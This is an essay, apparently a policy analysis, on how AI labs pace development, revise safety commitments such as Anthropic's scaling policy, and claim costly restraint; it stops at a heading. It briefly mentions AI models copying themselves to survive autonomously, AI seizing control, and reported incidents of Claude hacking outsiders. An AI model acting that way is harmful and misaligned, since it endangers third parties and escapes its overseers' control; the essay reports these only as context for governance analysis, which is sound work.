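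Anthropic has proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company says the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubts that this is a genuine call to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden capabilities supports Adler, because rivals can't respond to restraint or cheating that they can't see.

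On 29 September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promises internal safety controls on its models, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not mention speed. In Gan's model, it does not change the speed of the race, because each lab still gains as much from arriving early.

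The accord could still reduce the danger if it led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 percent of compute to 25, the racing labs would increase capability research to 75 percent, leaving none for customers. But the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 54, a slightly larger drop than one lab achieves by almost stopping. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the probability would fall to 4 percent. The audits might also help labs trust each other, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

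The AI Futures Project has suggested rules that would limit the speed of AI development directly. One would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, and to publish that research. Publication would discourage a lab from passing off capability work as safety research, since the lab would fund the work and its competitors would share the benefit. Gan extends this argument to capability research. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and the labs would voluntarily slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

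In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards before each increase in capability. This could lead labs to compete partly on safety, because the first lab with good enough safeguards could move ahead. It would also give great power to whoever decides which safeguards are good enough.

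Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing limits partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower figure. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A lab can calculate perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, long before release, which would help with the problem of hidden capabilities.

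But a limit on perplexity would leave out much of what a model gains in post-training. A lab at the limit could stop improving its base model and do more reinforcement learning instead, so the rule might change how labs race without slowing them much.

The legislation Amodei wants would address both the competition between labs and the secrecy that makes restraint fragile. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and give outside evaluators access to the labs.

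### The antitrust obstacle

A competition lawyer may see little difference between rivals agreeing to develop better products more slowly and rivals agreeing to restrict output. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance is more lenient towards qualifying joint ventures and work on common standards. It applies a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits instead of condemning it outright. A shared method for testing models fits these categories more easily than a shared cap on research. Even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards.

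Gan thinks the law could treat rules on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Customers would wait longer for better models, though more compute would be available to serve them with existing ones. Gan's model contains no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose overall. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics' related worry that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits.

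A law that set the pace for every lab would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule, not making a private agreement. But labs would still be tempted to cheat. When every lab slows equally, their relative positions stay the same, so a lab that secretly speeds up gains as much as it would have in an open race. In Gan's model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5, so inspectors would need to find the extra research well before the year was over.

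## Binding promises and case-by-case judgement

Until a law sets the pace for every lab, each lab decides for itself what to give up for safety. It can judge each model as it comes or make promises in advance, usually conditional commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going further". Anthropic was the first lab to publish a set of these commitments, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and has since rewritten them several times.

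### Why a lab might bind itself

Long before a lab builds a model, while a delay is still hypothetical, it can decide what would make the model too dangerous. Once the model is finished, customers are waiting, a rival may be about to release its own, and many people in the company have a reason to read an ambiguous test favourably. An early promise holds the lab to its calmer judgement, provided that breaking the promise would harm the lab.

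Suppose a delay would cost a lab $2 billion, and the lab values the extra safety at $500 million. It will keep its promise to delay only if breaking it would do more than $1.5 billion of damage through lost trust, departing staff or legal penalties. The cost of a delay grows with a lab's revenue, but the damage from a broken promise may not grow as fast. A promise that was strong enough for Anthropic in 2023 could be far too weak for a company that takes in $17 billion a quarter.

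The main argument against binding promises is that people set the thresholds before they understand the danger. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, according to the policy's changelog, the company decided that the levels of this ability it had first considered did not require those safeguards, and it replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. An irrevocable promise would have forced Anthropic to adopt safeguards it no longer thought necessary.

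Rigid promises can also distort the testing, because staff have an even stronger reason to find that a model is below the threshold if crossing it would mean a long pause rather than costly safeguards.

### The 2023 pledge and its exits

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model needed them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

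The pledge had an exit from the start, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, made this exit much wider and tied the pledge to what rivals did. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered them, it would have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

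Anthropic also narrowed some requirements as they came due. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than a theft. That may well be right, but when a company relaxes a requirement just as it takes effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something new or run out of time to comply.

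### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally."

Anthropic kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards as firm commitments, but no longer firmly committed to security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights. It also dropped its promise that, for models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

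In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must approve the decision.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in relation to competitors. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

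| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those rivals' risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
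| There is strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic therefore promises to delay when it is comfortably ahead or when all its rivals are careful. It makes no such promise for a close race in which only some labs are careful, which is roughly the race it is in. The promise to delay when all rivals are careful resembles the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found could be stable. But if every lab waited for strong evidence that all the others were careful, none would be the first to delay.

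Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two rules might lead to much the same safeguards. But labs know little about each other's safeguards, and under the new rule this uncertainty weighs against caution rather than for it.

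### The dispute over dropping the pledge

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

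Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It credits the old version with achievements including the classifiers against biological weapons and the similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months.

Some critics felt misled. One recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company "to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them not to release him, so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The critic argued that a promise its maker can rewrite at any time is not a commitment. Others said that people had chosen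 jobs because of the promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, agrees that the original gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. But he says the main goals were to push companies to build safeguards and to give regulators something to copy, and that a voluntary pause was never one of them. He adds that the early proposals for such policies had included escape clauses. The critics reply that employees had not described the pledge as depending on other companies.

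Karnofsky also thinks a unilateral pause might be right one day, but that nobody can specify the circumstances well enough in advance to promise one. This is a good argument against promising to pause under fixed conditions. It is less convincing against promising to follow a procedure, such as getting an outside body's consent before weakening a safeguard, because nobody has to foresee the circumstances to make that promise.

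Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and a report calling the risk unacceptable would cause less alarm if the company carried on. They also worry that other companies will drop their promises without becoming more transparent in return.

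They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more. For example, Amodei proposed a law on pacing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked Anthropic draft bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

### The threshold Anthropic has now met

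Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the competitor appendix does not cover, and later that month it gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold applied to models that could significantly help a team cause harm far worse than Covid-19. The new one applies to models that could stand in for scarce experts, but the harm need only be comparable to Covid-19.

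Version 3.4, from 8 July, narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress does not speed up. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

The policy's wording mattered almost at once. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below the factor of 2 that the policy requires, and METR calculated from the private version that it was 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the relevant researchers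 at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. When an estimate is this close, a company can conclude in good faith either that its models have crossed the threshold or that they have not.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

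Under the old policy, reaching a threshold like this would have required much stronger safeguards, and a pause if Anthropic didn't have them. Under the new one, Anthropic has to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically assess its models' alignment and report the results. It does not have to delay, because it promised to do so only when it is in the lead and there is clear evidence that no rival is close.

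Yet on 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next training run. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused general releases. The release pause has some basis in the policy, in which Anthropic promises to keep its weapons classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, but no clause required the training delay. A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had interpreted the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

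The delay is evidence that a lab can slow down without a binding pledge. But six weeks is a small test, and no published rule determines whether Anthropic should have waited longer or when it will delay again. Amodei describes the recent measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works much like the second version of Anthropic's policy. It requires certain safeguards, which OpenAI may relax if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

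Public acknowledgement is probably the most valuable of these conditions, because outsiders can tell whether OpenAI has met it. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival may mean little if the rival has hardly any safeguards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser on this point. In the February 2025 version, Google warns that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones, and that its own adoption may depend on whether they do. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments, but this change does not address what Google would do if a rival were careless.

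All three labs thus let their rivals' conduct affect their own safeguards. The reasoning is sensible for each lab, but it could lead them to weaken their safeguards one after another. If one lab lowered its safeguards to just above those of a careless competitor, the next could cite both to justify lowering its own.

### Promising a budget instead

A lab can also promise a fixed amount of resources for safety, which avoids arguments about thresholds. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence. It set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do the work.

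The pledge was smaller and vaguer than it sounded. It covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not what it acquired later, and it could mean setting aside that amount every year or spreading it over four years. If a lab's compute triples every year, over four years it will use 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times its first year's amount. Safety would get 0.8/40, or 2 percent of the total, under the first reading and 0.2/40, or half a percent, under the second.

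Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never settled which of these readings it meant. They also said that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike had left that month, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Because OpenAI had published neither its total compute nor the team's share, outsiders learned about the shortfall only from insiders.

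There are still few figures in 2026 for the share of resources that AI labs devote to safety. The 5 percent of compute in Gan's scenario is an assumption, and the 25 percent that the AI Futures Project suggested is a proposal. Anthropic's transfers of staff to safety work were sizeable, but we can't tell from them what share of its staff now works on safety or whether the people who moved will stay there.

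Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. For this promise to be worth more than OpenAI's pledge, Anthropic would have to specify the total, the period and what counts as safety, and let an auditor see the accounts. Even then, the promise would guarantee effort, not results. A minimum set as a percentage of current compute would have the advantage over a fixed sum of growing with the lab.

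### What outsiders can check, and what lasts

Promises to publish something by a certain date are the easiest to check. Anthropic must issue a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can see whether it has. Its Roadmap goals also have target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company reported on 19 October 2026 that it had completed the goal on 6 October. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and a lab that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach.

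Promises that depend on a model's capabilities are much harder to check, because the best evidence is inside the company. Outside reviewers help only as far as the lab lets them report what they find. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of the company's August report, but it made no redactions. For the later study of AI research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything, so readers at least know that much of the evidence is missing. Promises that depend on rivals are even harder to check, because an outsider would need to see inside several labs.

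A promise that is easy to check can still be changed. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in less than three years, including five times in 2026. Each revision appears in a public changelog, so the company can't easily change the policy in secret. A notice period would help. If Anthropic had to announce any weakening six months before it took effect, the old rule would still apply to the model that prompted the change.

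Staff are another restraint. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and a company that abandons the practice risks losing them. Anthropic still dropped its pledge to pause, perhaps because many employees agreed with the decision or thought the new policy was good enough.

Promises last longer when someone else has to agree to a change. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Anthropic meets that duty through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The law still lets a developer revise its framework, but a regulator can act if the company breaks a promise that is still in it. The pledge to pause was never in such a document. A lab can also make a promise hard to undo by handing over the resources at the start. If OpenAI had given the promised 20 percent to an independent institute in 2023,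 it could not have turned down the researchers' requests a few months later.

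## Telling real sacrifice from cheap restraint

Labs also give things up without having promised to, and they expect credit for it. To judge whether they deserve it, an outsider has to estimate how much better off the lab would have been, in money and in position against its rivals, if it had ignored safety. A lab's accounts show part of what it ended up with. The best evidence of what it would have had otherwise is in launch plans, sales forecasts and chip schedules, which labs keep private.

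A safeguard that requires little sacrifice can protect people as well as one that requires a lot. The size of the sacrifice matters mainly as evidence of what the lab will do when safety means giving up a lot. If a careless lab would have made the same decision for other reasons, the decision is weak evidence that this lab is careful.

### Why restraint can look dearer than it was

Suppose a lab holds back a model for four months and says that customers would have paid $1 billion a month for it. That sounds like a sacrifice of $4 billion, but the true figure could be much smaller:

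- A regulator would have blocked the release for the first month anyway, which leaves $3 billion.
- The lab has enough chips to serve only half the demand, which leaves $1.5 billion.
- A third of those sales are merely postponed, because the customers wait and buy later, which leaves $1 billion.
- The lab's reputation for caution brings in $400 million of other business, which leaves $600 million.

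In that case, the lab has given up 15 percent of what it claimed. The claim can also be too low, since a customer who signs with a rival during those four months may stay for years.

### The Mythos models

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. The danger was hacking. Anthropic said Mythos could find thousands of unpatched security holes in major operating systems, and its safeguards against attackers weren't ready.

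In April the company gave about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, access for defensive security work only, according to *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026). The company added about 150 more in early June. By then the earlier partners had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Everyone else had to wait, though some of the four months would presumably have passed anyway, because a lab needs time to test a finished model before selling it.

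Anthropic's revenue more than doubled during the hold, from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to a projected $10.9 billion in the second, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Revenue might still have grown faster with Mythos on sale. But if the hold had been preventing many sales, growth should have sped up once the hold ended, and instead it slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz blames this partly on stronger competition and partly on a requirement to store customers' data when they used Fable, another new Claude model.

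A shortage of chips may explain part of the delay. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the compute to serve Mythos at scale. This was an outsider's inference, but if he was right, the revenue Anthropic gave up depends on how much more each chip would have earned running Mythos instead of its predecessor, Opus. Early estimates suggested that Anthropic could charge partners about five times as much for Mythos. If Mythos also used five times the compute, a chip would earn the same running either model, and holding Mythos back would have cost no immediate revenue as long as there were enough Opus customers to fill every chip. If Mythos used only three times the compute, each chip would have earned two-thirds more running it.

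Still, a company that was only short of chips could have sold Mythos to the highest bidders. Anthropic instead limited access by purpose and offered to cover the first $100 million of its partners' costs. This suggests that safety was a real reason for holding the model back, though the offer also earned goodwill. Paulo Shakarian, an AI professor at Syracuse University, called the programme "pretty great brand-building", in Nolan's paraphrase, and thought it would appeal to the chief security officers who influence what large companies buy.

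Amodei says Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and some evidence supports this. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model, and for half of that time most customers couldn't buy it. But this was a lead in products, and Anthropic's own researchers could still use the model while it was held back from customers.

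The safeguards still caused problems for Anthropic after the release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was trying to loosen some of them because customers complained about refusals. Anthropic had also introduced a way to monitor business customers for misuse without storing their data. Outsiders can't easily interpret these changes, because a lab might reduce refusals by improving its filters or by accepting more risk.

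### Amodei's list and Calvin's

Amodei disclosed the length of the Mythos hold on 21 October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill had angered Calvin, who listed nine things the company had done in the past year and asked what kind of company it really was.

Calvin's best items concern rules. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and according to Mowshowitz's summary, its separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Its draft bill would have overridden state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic had also told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but it later walked the letter back. Other items concern speed,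 such as deals for $500 billion of compute and Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks.

Calvin added that if OpenAI had done all this, Anthropic's employees would have taken it as proof of greed, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). The challenge is fair because people tend to find good reasons for what their own side does.

Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety. They were the Mythos hold, strict safeguards on biology, support for California's SB 53, a clash with the Pentagon, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, a policy essay, detailed safety reports, and a gift of stock to a public benefit fund. He called Calvin's items on chips and compute ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and agreed that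 Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better.

The clash with the Pentagon is probably the strongest example on Amodei's list. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War named the company a supply-chain risk. The government was pushing Anthropic to loosen its limits, and the company lost those contracts outright. The dispute may have won Anthropic admirers, but it would have been a risky way to seek them. It is weaker evidence of sacrifice to reduce catastrophic risk, since half the dispute was about surveillance.

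The biology safeguards are better evidence on that point. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. If so, an outsider could check the rivals' sales pitches.

Other items are less convincing. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them may benefit the company, although Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. The gift of stock is the largest item in dollars. Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) puts it at 5 percent or more, which would have been worth about $88 billion at the end of the first day's trading. But giving away shares delays nothing and doesn't by itself make a model safer.

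Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot in the decisions on Amodei's list, and he doesn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he believes that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the decision, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. His view of the list seems about right, but a list of sacrifices can't show how often a company decided against making one. Calvin's list has the opposite bias. To compare them, an outsider would need a record of every major decision in which safety and revenue conflicted, including those where the company chose revenue.

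Some critics think the size of the sacrifices is irrelevant. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Someone who believes that could accept every item on Amodei's list and still think the sacrifices far too small.

Amodei's own strategy, which he calls a "race to the top", also contains a tension. Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices attract customers and staff, so that other labs copy them. The better this works, the less Anthropic sacrifices. That would be good for safety, but outsiders would know little about what Anthropic would do if restraint stopped benefiting the company.

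### What Anthropic told investors

When a company sells shares, it has to warn buyers about anything that might reduce the shares' value, including its own principles. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its October 2026 prospectus that its assessments of a model may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use, which it decides case by case. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

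Anthropic gives up little by writing these warnings, but they make a later sacrifice easier, because shareholders who bought after reading them can hardly say that a delay surprised them. The warnings don't oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

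Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. He also reads the prospectus as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. An investor could therefore have bought the shares expecting either caution or speed. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors would discount the stock because the company must balance their interests against humanity's.

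Few shareholders could enforce the trust agreement meant to protect Anthropic's mission. Sharma explains that outside investors can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year. With the company valued at more than $1 trillion, that probably requires a stake of tens of billions of dollars.

Sharma, who works on AI standards, suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic could survive such a delay. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, enough for more than three years of compute and infrastructure at the third quarter's rate of spending. A long pause would be harder, because Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute and needs fast-growing revenue to pay for it.

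### What the share price shows

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay. Other coverage put the rise at about 7 percent. On paper, an 8 percent rise was worth at least $80 billion, around ten times what Anthropic takes in over six weeks, so one might conclude that the delay paid for itself.

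One day's move can't support that. The shares had dipped below $83 the week before and must have closed at about $91.50 on the previous trading day, so they had already climbed about 10 percent without any such announcement. They had traded for only six days before the 30th, too few to establish how much they normally move in a day. If daily moves followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percent, a rise of 8 percent or more would happen by chance on about one day in 18.

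Amodei also announced other measures that day and proposed a law that would bind Anthropic's rivals too. Investors may have liked the proposed law and disliked the delay, or they may have feared a longer pause and been relieved. A better estimate of the delay's effect would subtract the day's movement in other AI companies' shares and look at several such announcements. For now, the rise is weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish restraint.

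### Similar decisions at OpenAI and Google

In February 2019, long before Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-2, said the full version was too dangerous to release, and then released it in stages over the rest of the year, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. Amodei led the team that built it, and Jack Clark made the public case for withholding it and later co-founded Anthropic. The hold lasted longer than the one on Mythos but probably cost much less, because OpenAI wasn't yet selling access to language models.

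Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Argon to selected users for about two weeks in October 2026 is closer to the Mythos case. In April, OpenAI was reportedly also planning a limited rollout, for a product with advanced cybersecurity skills. A lab that holds back a model loses fewer customers if its rivals restrict similar models, so it gives up less revenue as the practice spreads.

### Tests for a claimed sacrifice

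An outsider can't observe V₀ but can look for signs of it:

- Were customers already waiting for chips? If the lab was rationing its older models during the hold, it may have had little capacity to sell the new one.
- What did less cautious rivals do under the same laws? If they held back similar models for as long, the lab probably gave up little by doing so.
- Did customers leave, or did they wait? A jump in rivals' sales during the hold, with no recovery afterwards, would point to a real loss.
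- Did the lab keep the restriction after it began to hurt? If it loosened the restriction, outside testers could check whether the model had become easier to misuse.
- Would the lab's supporters give a rival the same credit for the same decision?

An evaluator with employee-like access could compare the decision with the lab's planned launch date and sales forecast from before the safety concern arose.

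## How to make a trade-off explicit and defensible

Outsiders could judge a sacrifice more easily if the lab wrote down, before deciding, what it expected to lose and how much danger it expected to remove. The lab would also need a rule for when the reduction justifies the loss. Other dangerous industries have used three such rules for decades, but each relies on something AI developers don't yet have.

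### Limits, sums and gross disproportion

Some regulators set a fixed limit on acceptable risk. American aviation rules, for example, require that a failure that would destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can't sell an aircraft that exceeds the limit, however expensive it would be to fix. Engineers can estimate whether a design complies because they know how often its parts fail.

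Cost-benefit analysis compares the risk a measure removes with the measure's cost, regardless of how much risk remains. It is the cost-loss rule applied to everyone's losses, including those of people who have no dealings with the company.

Britain requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required mine owners to secure their roadways as far as was reasonably practicable, and the Board argued that propping up all of them would be too expensive. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

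Parliament applied the same standard to workplaces generally in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act also protects members of the public, and it requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

Regulators express "grossly" as a disproportion factor, F. A company may refuse a measure only when

C > F × (p₀ − p₁)L,

where C is the measure's cost, L the loss, and p₀ and p₁ its probabilities without and with the measure. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the nuclear inspectorate suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, it suggested 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for the factor but expects it to rise with the risk. It also doesn't accept that a company can't afford a measure as a reason to refuse it, so a lab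 could count lost sales but could not plead that a delay would bankrupt it.

The rule applies to risks below a ceiling. The HSE generally treats a risk as intolerable if a member of the public faces more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, or if an accident that could kill 50 or more people has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in a year.

### What the rules need

To use a fixed limit, a lab needs a trustworthy estimate of the total risk and someone with the authority to set the limit. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability, because risk is what people care about, but that they are much harder to apply reliably. They advise companies to set a risk limit, use it to choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds. They think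 regulators would be the most legitimate people to set the risk limit.

Cost-benefit analysis requires knowing the change in risk rather than the total risk, but nobody can measure either. The British rule can tolerate rougher figures because a factor of ten leaves room for error. But most British companies comply by following recognised good practice, and calculate only when that practice is unsettled or the stakes are unusually high.

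AI labs have little settled practice to follow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no established way to measure whether an AI system would try to seize control, and that companies' claims about such risks are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce evidence before anyone tries to certify safety. The British rule also depends on a regulator or court that can overrule the company about what counts as "gross", and no regulator or court does this for AI catastrophes.

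### A decision record for an invented lab

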